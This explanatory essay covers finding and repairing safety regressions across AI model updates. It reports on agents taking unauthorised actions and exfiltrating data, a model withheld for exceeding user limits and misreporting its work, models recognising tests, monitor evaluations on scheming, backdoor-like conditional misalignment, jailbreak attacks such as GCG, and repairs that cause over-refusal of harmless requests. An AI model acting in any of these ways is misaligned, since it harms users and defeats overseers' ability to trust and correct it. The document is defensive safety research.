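It can also describe a counterfactual, or what would have happened if something had been different. If the developer had sent the role-play prompts to the old version and everything else to the new one, the number of violations would have fallen from 280 to 174. We can calculate this from the results because both versions answered every prompt. But sending all harassment and self-harm prompts to the old version instead would also have left 174 violations. The counterfactual is useful for deciding when to fall back on the old version, but it doesn't show which description is right.

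Neither figure shows which change in training caused the rise. The developers may have added fiction to the training data, removed safety examples written as role-play, or changed a reward that affected role-play more than other prompts, and any of these could produce the same table. To test the first possibility, they could retrain the model without the added fiction and see whether the rise disappears.

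Operations engineers also find that locating the region where a metric changed doesn't explain why it changed. In one of Bhagwan and colleagues' cases, the analysis traced a drop in advertisements per search to queries such as "pope" and "papal election". A person had to work out that an election in the Vatican had led people to search for terms on which advertisers rarely bid. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues say the most significant risk of their method is mistaking such arithmetic for a real-world cause.

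Methods that model causes directly can give different results from the arithmetic method. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on yearly revenue changes for two sellers on an online shopping site. For one seller, the contributions of page views and the conversion rate (the share of views that lead to a sale) were swapped between the two methods. For the other, only the arithmetic method ranked the conversion rate as the second most important cause.

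The researchers then ran simulations in which they knew the true causes. The arithmetic method failed when one factor influenced another. The causal method ranked the factors correctly only when it had the right diagram of which factors affect which, and with 30 observations it was unreliable even then. For a language model, the diagram would have to include the training data and rewards, which a table of prompts and verdicts doesn't contain.

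### Testing whether the set is stable

A different sample of prompts might lead to a different explaining set. The developer can estimate how likely this is by resampling. A program draws 10,000 prompts from the original 10,000 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then reruns the whole selection on them. It does this perhaps 1,000 times and counts how often it selects each region. If an algorithm learned the regions from the data, the program also has to relearn them from each new sample.

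In the invented example, an approximate calculation gives these probabilities of reaching the target in a new sample:

| Set | Target of 90% | Target of 80% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Role-play | 82% | Over 99% |
| Harassment role-play and self-harm role-play | 60% | 95% |

The pair often misses the 90% target, even though both regions nearly always show a large rise. The pair's original share was 92%, so a few extra violations elsewhere can push it below 90%. A selection program would then add a third region, often one that had risen only by chance. If small changes to the target alter the set, the developer should report the regions that appear in nearly every sample and treat the others as uncertain.

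Resampling cannot separate two descriptions that fit almost the same prompts. If nearly all the role-play prompts in a test are long and nearly all the direct ones are short, "role-play" and "long prompts" will explain similar shares of the increase in every sample. A program might pick the same one each time because of a tiny difference, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Li and colleagues removed such ambiguous cases from their simulated faults, so their accuracy figures do not measure how well the methods handle them.

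The developer should therefore list every set that is about as small as the best one and explains nearly as much of the increase, then write prompts that distinguish between them. Here, those would be short role-play prompts and long direct ones. If role-play is the right description, 500 short role-play prompts would typically produce about 26 new violations and 5 fixed ones, while the long direct prompts would show little change. A thousand prompts chosen this way can show which description is right, while another 10,000 of the original kind might not.

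### When no small set exists

Sometimes an update makes the model worse almost everywhere. Suppose that violations in the invented example had risen by the same 65% in all six regions. The total would still increase by 110, but explaining 90% of that increase would take five of the six regions, which contain 95% of the prompts. No region's share of the violations would have changed, so Adtributor's surprise would be zero in every region. The developer should then report a general regression and look for a fix that isn't specific to particular regions.

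The increase may also come from many small, unrelated failures. Reporting the largest share of the increase that one, two and three regions can explain is more informative than adding regions until they explain 90%. If two regions explain 60% and each further region adds 2%, repairing those two is still worthwhile, but the remaining 40% needs a different approach.

The failures may also share a feature that nobody recorded. PSqueeze checks for this by measuring how well its best explanation fits the data, and warns the engineer if the fit is poor. When Li and colleagues deleted attributes from their simulated data, the program detected the missing ones with an average F1 score of 0.90. It did worse when a remaining attribute was closely related to the deleted one, because that attribute still seemed to explain the fault. A good fit therefore does not rule out a missing attribute, and the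 developer would still need to test the description on new prompts.

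## What before-and-after comparisons of real models show

A small explaining set exists only if most of the safety failures an update adds are in a few regions of the input space. System cards are the best public evidence on whether this is true of real updates, because developers often use them to compare a new model with its predecessor category by category.

### Category scores in OpenAI's cards

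OpenAI tests its models on Production Benchmarks, which are sets of difficult conversations modelled on real use. The score for a category is the share of responses that don't break the relevant policy, so the violation rate is 100% minus the score.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking in 13 categories. OpenAI described the two models as comparable overall, with "light regressions" in harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. The violation rate rose from 18.5% to 25.3% for harassment and from 11.7% to 16.1% for hate. The rate for sexual content rose only from 9.4% to 10.5%, but the rate for sexual content involving minors rose from 4.7% to 9.9%.

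The rise in violations was less concentrated than this short list suggests. The violation rate rose in ten of the 13 categories, fell in two and stayed the same in one. If each category had been equally likely to get better or worse, independently of the others, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. The categories are probably not independent, so this is weak evidence of a slight general decline in safety.

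With every category weighted equally, the average violation rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points, which hides nearly all of these changes. The rate for mental health fell from 53.4% to 31.6%, and that improvement and a smaller one for personal data cancel most of the rises. Among the ten categories that got worse, it takes five to account for 80% of the combined rise.

Whether a comparison finds a regression also depends on which older version is used as the baseline. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant in all 13 categories, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance (encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot).

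### One update measured twice

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) adds a significance test to the category scores, using an exact McNemar test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. Only two of the eight categories, gore and sexual content, differed significantly, and the newer model did worse on both.

In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gave new scores for the same two models. OpenAI warns against comparing scores between cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. But OpenAI tested both models the same way for each card, so we can compare the size of the regression across cards.

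| Violation rate, GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant | May card | Change (points) | August card | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gore | 13.3% → 29.7% | +16.4 | 18.8% → 39.6% | +20.8 |
| Sexual content | 14.3% → 19.4% | +5.1 | 11.2% → 16.4% | +5.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 15.5% → 19.0% | +3.5 | 12.8% → 17.1% | +4.3 |
| Hate | 9.6% → 17.3% | +7.7 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 5.7% | +5.7 | 5.7% → 7.5% | +1.8 |
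| Self-harm | 11.6% → 12.2% | +0.6 | 15.4% → 15.6% | +0.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 7.5% → 6.6% | −0.9 | 9.9% → 8.7% | −1.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.3% → 4.3% | −3.0 | 6.6% → 4.3% | −2.3 |

The two significant regressions reappeared in August at a similar size. Hate had the second-largest rise in May, but it was not significant, and it was gone by August. By then both models passed every hate prompt, so the test had clearly changed, and chance may not be the only reason the rise disappeared. The other categories may have kept many of their prompts, in which case the August results are not fully independent of the May results.

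The choice of an explaining set would have changed too. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts in each category, so outsiders can only roughly estimate each category's contribution. If we weight the categories equally, gore and sexual content account for 61% of the net increase in May and 90% in August. The smallest set that reaches 80% in May is gore, hate and extremism, which omits sexual content even though its regression persisted and includes hate, whose regression didn't. Discarding the unclear rises before looking for a small set, as the previous section recommends, would have avoided that mistake.

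The same two categories, gore and sexual content, got worse again in the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared it with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which had lowered both rates. The violation rate rose from 17.3% to 23.5% for gore and from 3.0% to 8.6% for sexual content, and no other category in that set of tests changed significantly. GPT-5.6 Luna, released the same day, differed significantly from the June update only on gore, where its rate was lower, at 13.5%.

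The safety behavior of OpenAI's chat models may be most easily disturbed on gore and sexual content. These categories may also just have more test prompts than the others, which would make changes in them easier to detect. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the sample sizes.

### What the missing sample sizes hide

The scores sometimes show how small a test is. On the May card, GPT-5.3 Instant had no violations for extremism and GPT-5.5 Instant had a rate of 5.7%, so all of the violations were new. The change was not significant, but six new violations with none fixed would have been (p = 0.03), so there were at most five. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored 98.1% on the same test. If each prompt was run once and counted equally, the test must have had 53 prompts, with three violations after the update.

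With 53 prompts, a regression has to reach at least 11 percentage points to be significant, so a finding of "no significant difference" rules out very little. The newest results have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra performed as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better in its safety tests. An appendix adds that GPT-6 Sol got worse on extremism and GPT-6 Luna on sexual content involving minors, but that neither change was significant. A reader who doesn't know how many prompts were used can't tell whether the regressions were small or the tests were too weak to detect large ones.

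In the August tests for users under 18, the violation rate for eating disorders was 36.5% for the June update and 19.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI found no significant differences in any of the teen categories. Since this 17-point improvement was not significant, a regression of the same size might not have been either.

Testing only against the previous model can also miss a slow decline in safety. For sexual content involving minors, the violation rates of four successive Instant models on the May card were 7.6%, 9.2%, 15.5% and 19.0%. OpenAI tested only the last increase, which was not statistically significant, but the rate more than doubled over the whole series. The risk grows when updates are frequent, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 alone. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping one older version as a fixed reference and comparing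 each new version with both that reference and the previous version.

The cards also omit the flips and don't subdivide the categories. An engineer who reads that results on gore got worse can't tell whether the failures came from fiction, medical questions or descriptions of the news.

### Regressions narrower than a topic

Other results suggest that a finer division would often be useful. On OpenAI's ordinary self-harm test, GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate was 6.6%, close to the June update's 6.3%. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, where an artificial user reacts to the model's replies and tries to draw out bad ones, the rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a significant increase. The rates from the two tests aren't comparable, because the ordinary test counts only the final response and the simulation counts every message from the model. Still, the regression depended on the form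 of the conversation as well as its topic, which neither test alone would have shown.

The user's age may matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol got worse on gore and sexual content in the general tests, but its violation rates in the corresponding teen tests fell slightly, from 16.8% to 12.8% for gore and from 3.8% to 2.9% for sexual content. Neither drop was significant, and the teen tests use different prompts and stricter rules. Still, the results suggest that the regression may not extend to conversations where the model applies its rules for teenagers. Running the same prompts with and without those rules would test this.

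The most concentrated regression in these comparisons is between two Anthropic models. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gave a harmless response to 97.84% of single-turn harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. The violation rate roughly tripled, from 0.73% to 2.16%. Almost all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Since that category's rate rose by more than 20 points and the overall rate by only 1.43, the category can't have contained more than about 7% of the prompts, which makes it an explaining set with one region and very low coverage.

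This regression could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic had only just added the category for substances, and with its previous categories it would not have singled out these requests. On a harder set of prompts, Mythos Preview gave a harmless response 99.14% of the time, about the same as other models, so a developer who ran only that set would have seen no problem. The comparison is less direct evidence about updates than OpenAI's because it is between two different models rather than two versions of one.

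### Agents and kinds of behaviour

Developers often sort the failures of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, by what the model did rather than what the user asked. OpenAI estimated how GPT-6 Sol would behave in Codex, its coding agent, by simulating 50,319 internal tasks with both that model and GPT-5.6 Sol. A labelling system flagged misaligned actions and graded their severity. Flags of severity 3 or higher fell from 66 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 42 with GPT-6 Sol. If each flag came from a different task, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 3% of the time.

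Milder flags also fell, from 19.67% to 14.80% of tasks, with the largest decreases in ignoring instructions, concealing uncertainty, and deception. But flags for exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) increased. A developer who looked for regions only after a rise in the total would have missed this increase.

GPT-6.1 Terra's results follow a similar pattern. IT之家's *OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*, a Chinese news report based on BleepingComputer's coverage, gives 22 serious flags in 48,690 simulated tasks, 42% fewer than for GPT-6 Sol. However, several milder flags, including those for exfiltration and destructive actions, were more frequent for Terra than for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In a multi-agent coding test, Terra took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 samples (13.75%), compared with 1.25% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

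A regression in one or two kinds of behaviour can be serious enough to stop a release. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI cancelled the public release because the model had become worse at staying within users' limits and at reporting truthfully what it had done. The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. These changes may be connected, since a model trained to keep going despite obstacles may also keep going when it lacks permission.

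To turn such a finding into a region of the input space, an engineer would still have to identify which tasks lead the model to exceed its permissions, such as those that can't be finished with the user's own tools.

### Hard prompts and ordinary use

OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, so the violation rates don't estimate how often users see a violation. The scores weight each kind of failure by how much trouble it caused in the past, and a failure that only the new version has may barely appear.

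Selecting prompts this way can also exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Across five categories of harm, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood between 6% and 59% of the attacks, while Astra withstood between 92% and 98%. OpenAI notes that low scores for earlier models were expected because the attacks were designed to defeat them. To check that the gain was not limited to familiar attacks, the company generated half of the prompts with an attacking model it had not used in training.

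From one model to the next, the failure rate can rise on hard prompts but fall in ordinary use. On the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.1 Thinking's violation rate for emotional reliance was 21.5%, up from 18.8% for the old model. But in OpenAI's A/B test, which gave some users the old model and others the new one, the new model did better with high statistical confidence. The hard conversations in the benchmarks are usually very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models, so a model could get better at avoiding a first mistake but worse at recovering from an earlier model's.

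OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a way to estimate a model's failure rates in ordinary use before its release. OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to GPT-5.2 Thinking and removed identifying details. It then had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final response for each conversation, and labelled the new responses automatically. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, even without its other safeguards.

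That is about one violation in 2,100 responses. On the hard conversations, GPT-5.1 Thinking's harassment violation rate was 25.3%, hundreds of times higher, though the difference between the models may explain part of the gap. A region's share of the failures on a hard set could therefore differ greatly from its share in actual use.

The old model wrote the earlier replies, so the method misses failures that build up over a conversation with the new model. Traffic also changes over time, and OpenAI can't perfectly reconstruct the tools and files available in the original conversation. Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI says its previous research could predict whether a new model would cause very large increases in the true rates.

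Detecting smaller increases requires very large samples. If the developer drew a separate sample for each version, it would need about 50,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the harassment rate. It would need about 500,000 per version to detect the same doubling in a region that makes up a tenth of the traffic. The judge would also have to be extremely accurate, because even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about twice as many false alarms as real violations.

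A developer can therefore use hard prompts to find the regions that got worse, then use the traffic sample to estimate how much each one affects users.

Agents may also notice that a simulation is a test, so a new version could look safer because it recognises tests more often. In the Codex simulations, GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs of this recognition in 4.76% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task where any of the three simulated models showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags. This check can't remove cases where a model recognised the test without writing it down.

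### Tracing a drop to the test itself

OpenAI has published one investigation that closely resembles locating a safety regression, although it didn't concern violations. It measured how well a monitoring model could detect misbehaviour by reading another model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Across 13 evaluations in 24 environments, the monitor was somewhat worse overall at detecting misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking than by GPT-5 Thinking.

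OpenAI found substantial drops in two groups of environments. One group, agentic misalignment, contained three environments, and its whole drop came from one of them, Anti-Scheming. OpenAI then reviewed the cases that the monitor had got wrong. Many were disagreements about what to count, because the monitor had flagged behaviour that was suspicious in general while the grader counted only one specific kind of failure.

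The other group tested whether the monitor detected when a model's memory had influenced its answer. The monitor often flagged reasoning that did use the memory, but the grader registered no effect on the final answer. OpenAI concluded that much of the measured regression probably came from the tests, though it could not rule out other explanations. It plans to leave both tests out of future cards until it has improved them.

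Dividing the drop by environment was still worthwhile, because it narrowed the investigation to a few sets of responses that people could read.

### General causes and concentrated failures

Research on models' internals suggests that regressions should be widespread. The models in *DataShield* became more likely to comply after harmless fine-tuning, and Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others. If a model has something like a single threshold for refusing, an update that shifts it should affect every topic.

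A general cause can still produce concentrated violations, because some topics are much closer to the threshold than others. Suppose an update triples the odds of a violation on every prompt, where the odds are the probability of a violation divided by the probability of an acceptable response. A category with a violation rate of 0.1% rises to 0.3%, while one with a rate of 5% rises to 13.6%. If the two categories have the same number of prompts, the riskier one accounts for 98% of the increase. An engineer would find a very small explaining set even though the update had weakened the model everywhere.

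One way to tell the difference is to compare regions that started with similar violation rates. In the invented example, the rate rose from 2.0% to 2.1% for direct harassment and from 2.0% to 6.0% for self-harm role-play after the update. A general increase in the odds would have raised both by about the same amount, so the update must have affected self-harm role-play in particular.

GPT-5.5 Instant's regression also looks specific. On the August card, GPT-5.3 Instant's violation rates were 18.8% for gore and 15.4% for self-harm. The update multiplied the odds of a violation by 2.8 for gore but left them almost unchanged for self-harm. If the odds for self-harm had risen as much, its violation rate would have reached about 34% instead of 15.6%. For non-violent wrongdoing, the odds fell by more than a third. A uniform change in the model's threshold for refusing can't by itself explain changes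 in opposite directions, though it could have contributed.

A general change explains the results for GPT-5.1 Thinking better. Its odds of a violation rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 for harassment, hate, violence and violent wrongdoing, even though the starting violation rates for these categories ranged from 4.6% to 18.5%. Other categories fit less well, since the odds more than doubled for self-harm instructions and for sexual content involving minors, and barely changed for non-violent wrongdoing. The sample sizes are unknown, so some of those differences could be noise.

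The evidence on Mythos Preview fits two explanations. It refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6, which is what a lower threshold for answering requests on all topics would produce. The failures on drug requests could then be the first visible effect of that general change. But Anthropic might equally have trained the model to be more open about drugs in particular. To find out, an engineer could take harmful requests on other topics that Opus 4.6 answered about as often as drug requests, and run them many times on both models. If Mythos Preview answers those more often than Opus 4.6 does, the problem extends beyond drugs.

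## Repairing the regions found and checking the repair

A developer who knows which regions got worse can filter the model's responses there, send those prompts to the old version, or retrain the model. Each repair can cause new problems, most often by making the model refuse harmless requests. The developer therefore needs to run the same before-and-after comparison on the repaired system as on the update.

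### Filtering the responses

A filter is often the quickest repair because it leaves the model unchanged. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content, and OpenAI released it with an additional system-level measure to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. The company restricts sexual content and gore more tightly for users it believes may be under 18. OpenAI tested the model without system-level safeguards, so the published scores don't show how many of the added violations these measures stop.

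Knowing the region makes it possible to filter only there, which blocks fewer acceptable responses. Suppose a filter catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable responses. Using it on all 10,000 prompts in the invented example would stop 252 violations and block 97 acceptable responses. Using it only on role-play would stop 154 violations and block 23 acceptable responses, leaving 126 violations in total, fewer than the 170 before the update.

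The filter and the judge should be different models. If one model does both jobs, the judge will pass every violation that the filter missed, and the measured violation rate will fall to zero.

### Sending prompts to the old version

Sending every role-play prompt to the old version would leave 174 violations in the invented example. The developer would also have to keep both versions running and recognise role-play prompts as they arrive, and users who send those prompts would lose whatever the update had improved.

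Another approach is to predict which individual prompts will flip, without describing a region. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this on accuracy. They studied five updates within the same model families, using open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and looked for questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one did not. They compared several warning signals, including:

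- confidence, or how probable the new version considers its own answer;
- likelihood drift, for which both versions calculate the probability of the new version's answer, and a large difference suggests that the update changed the model's behaviour on that question.

The best signal varied by task. Confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and was usually enough for simpler maths. Likelihood drift and a related signal helped more often on harder maths and programming, but not for every update.

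The signals also became weaker under realistic conditions, where it isn't known in advance which questions the old version would get right. On one multiple-choice benchmark, confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on questions that the old version had answered correctly. On all questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that neither version can answer.

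Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. For an update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, likelihood-type signals caught 29.4% of the flips on a programming benchmark, while confidence caught none. Of the three cases they highlight, only this one had a clear net gain. The gain was 1.8 percentage points, or three more correct answers on the benchmark's 164 problems. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer could expect to do worse on a new update.

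A region's description may be a better guide if the failures are concentrated. In the invented example, harassment role-play makes up 10% of the prompts. Sending those prompts to the old version would prevent 70 of the 165 new violations, or 42%, but bring back 9 old ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether real safety regressions are concentrated enough for this to work equally well.

### Training on new examples

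Retraining can repair the model itself. The developer writes or collects more prompts that fit the region's description, pairs them with good responses, and trains the model further on these pairs. For role-play, the examples should include harmless stories with helpful responses, or the model may learn to refuse all role-play.

Language models can now do much of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that fine-tunes a model to remove a specified safety failure with little human help. The agent reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias, and did better than baselines that did not adapt to the results.

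In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to mitigate ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without losing general capability. In its longer write-up, Anthropic measures success by how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closes. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%.

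In the invented example, the role-play region has 171 violations, and the update added 106 of them. Undoing the regression would therefore require closing 62% of the gap in that region on this measure.

To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues measured general capabilities, tested the repaired models on a safety benchmark that the agents had not used, and ran Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations over many turns. They also applied the best methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over to all of these tests. They write that the methods "largely" preserved capability, which is more cautious than the summary's statement that the methods did not degrade it.

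These results concern failures that someone had already defined and built benchmarks for. A newly discovered region has no benchmark, so the developer must first create one from its description.

### Removing the training data responsible

If the update was a round of fine-tuning, the developer may be able to find the examples that caused the harm, remove them and repeat the training. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) does this with gradient attribution. It aims to find harmful examples that look innocent, which ordinary content filters miss.

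The gradient of an example describes how the model's error on it changes as each weight changes. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, to make the example's response more probable. If g(a) is the gradient for training example a and g(b) is the gradient for unsafe response b, a small training step of size η on a changes the model's error on b by about

−η × g(a)·g(b).

When the product g(a)·g(b) is positive, training on example a makes the unsafe response more probable. An example about arithmetic can therefore have a high score without containing anything harmful.

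A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so the researchers compressed it. They used only the last four blocks of a small Qwen model, reduced each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 grid, and stored an approximation of the grid as two lists of 32 numbers. This let them process all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight GPUs. They scored each example by comparing it with groups of similar unsafe responses from another dataset, removed the 20% with the highest scores, and trained models on the rest.

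The table shows how often the GCG attack succeeded. This attack adds a string of text to a harmful request and adjusts the string to make the model more likely to comply.

| Attack success rate | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
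| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%" in the three smaller models, which is the relative size of Qwen's fall from 47.7% to 37.0%. Success rates for attacks spread over several turns of conversation fell by 3 to 7 points. For two of the four models, a fall of that size could be due to differences between training runs.

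Capability mostly stayed about the same. Qwen's score for following instructions rose from 37.2% to 46.1%, but removing examples at random raised it to 45.2%, so the choice of examples can't explain most of the gain. Refusals of harmless requests changed by less than 4 points in every model.

The filter's selections are hard to interpret. Within one set of maths problems, it removed examples with failed program runs unusually often. It also removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets made up largely of harmful or adversarial requests, and one of the removed examples was a plain refusal. Reddy and colleagues call the patterns in the removed data suggestive, because they didn't test whether any particular kind of example causes the harm.

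The method's accuracy also depends on the model. In a separate test, the researchers examined models that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). The score separated insecure training examples from secure ones with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

To repair one region, a developer could use that region's new violations as the unsafe responses in the comparison. Reddy and colleagues suggest a similar approach for individual categories of harm, but they tested only safety in general.

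### Targeted and untargeted repair at equal cost

None of these studies compares repairing a located region with an untargeted repair that uses the same resources. The closest comparison is between removing 20% of Tulu 3 at random and removing 20% by gradient. Attacks succeeded 3 to 15 percentage points less often after gradient removal. This is good evidence that it matters which training examples are removed, but it doesn't show that locating the failures among users' prompts leads to a better repair.

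In a direct test, the developer would train two copies of the updated model on the same number of new examples. One copy would get examples only from the regions found, and the other would get examples from every region. The developer would then compare the two copies' violations on held-out prompts. If the update had weakened the model in general, the copy trained on every region could easily do better.

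### Which prompts to use for the check

Checking a repair requires three sets of prompts:

- fresh prompts from the repaired region, to see whether the violations have stopped;
- harmless prompts that resemble the region, to see whether the model now refuses too much;
- prompts from all other regions, to see whether the repair caused violations elsewhere.

Testing the repair on the same prompts that revealed the problem would make the repair look more effective than it is, because some of the original violations were due to chance and the model may have learned the right responses to those exact prompts.

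The fresh prompts should go to the old, updated and repaired versions of the model. If the repair lowered role-play's violation rate from 6.84% to its old level of 2.6%, separate samples of about 390 prompts per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Showing that the rate is back to its old level takes more prompts, because even with about 1,950 per version, the 95% interval for the difference between the old and repaired versions would extend one percentage point either side of the estimate.

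### Refusals around a repaired failure

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built a test for the first two sets of prompts. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given real help with a harmful request, 50 cases per model. For each case, a language model wrote 29 related prompts, making 30 with the original:

- 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings;
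- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure as the original;
- 5 harmless prompts that reuse its harmful words.

A good repair makes the model refuse the 20 harmful prompts and answer the 10 harmless ones. The researchers tested four repairs based on activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it responds but not its weights. AST always pushes the activity towards refusal. CAST does so only when the activity matches a certain pattern, and AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the strength of the push. The table shows results for two of the four main models, along with the change in accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

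| Repair | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU (points) | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.5 | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.8 | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.0 |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.2 | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.2 |
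| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.1 | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.5 |

All four repairs carried over to prompts well beyond the original ones, but most also made the models refuse many harmless prompts. A general exam such as MMLU is not enough to check for this. CAST barely changed either model's MMLU score, yet it lowered the share of harmless prompts answered by 26 percentage points for Llama and 22 for Gemma.

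A repair can also work well around the failure but reduce performance elsewhere. On a small Qwen model, AlphaSteer raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 92.5%, and the model still answered 94.2% of the harmless ones, but its MMLU score fell by 4.9 points. A developer who tested only the area around the failure would have missed that loss.

The two kinds of harmless prompt help diagnose over-refusal. Llama with AlphaSteer mostly refused prompts that shared the harmful request's structure, while Gemma with CAST refused more of those that shared its words. After repairing a model's failures on harassment role-play, an engineer could similarly test harmless stories about harassment separately from factual questions about it.

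Before any repair, the models already refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts, although they had complied with every original prompt. A score after the repair is therefore hard to judge without the score before it. The test counts only refusals as successes on harmful prompts, so a response that engages with the request but gives no dangerous details would count as a failure.

Canesse and colleagues tested steering, so their figures may not apply to retraining. They also repaired failures from many topics rather than one region, and they leave open how to combine results when many repairs might interfere with each other.

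### When only the measured part is repaired

A region can look repaired because the test prompts share a feature with the repair's training examples. Suppose 90% of the role-play test prompts ask for a story and 10% ask for a film script, and both have a violation rate of 6.84%. If the repair eliminates violations in stories but leaves the rate for scripts unchanged, the measured rate falls to 0.7%. But if half of users' role-play requests are for scripts, the violation rate in actual use is 3.4%, still higher than before the update.

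In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this kind of hidden failure in real models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then tried to repair the model by training it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation.

On eight standard questions, the repaired models gave almost no misaligned answers. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the models to fill in a template and answer as a Python string, as in a programming task. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

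The remaining effect was small. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of the eight questions from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. Most of the misaligned behaviour occurred on two of the questions.

GPT-4o was trained on the harmless conversations and the insecure code mixed together in a single round. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time with the coding system prompt. A developer who tested only the standard questions would have thought the mixture was safe.

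The cue can also be unrelated to code. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on a mix of harmless recipes and poisonous recipes for fish dishes. The model responded normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A developer should therefore test the repair on prompts that vary in features the repair did not use, such as format, language, system prompt and number of turns. If the developer knows which training data caused the regression, some of the test prompts should resemble that data. A clean result still applies only to the features the developer varied.

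### Limiting regressions during training

A developer can also try to limit regressions during fine-tuning. Many methods penalize the average loss of safety, but an average can hide a severe loss on a few prompts.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove this by construction. Let Z ≥ 0 be the amount by which safety gets worse on a random prompt. For any limit μ on the average of Z, any threshold τ > μ, and any share α such that ατ < μ, the average can stay within μ while Z exceeds τ on a share α of prompts. For example, if safety gets worse by 0.12 on 15% of prompts and doesn't change on the rest, the average is only 0.018. A limit of 0.02 on the average would allow this, even if any loss above 0.1 were unacceptable.

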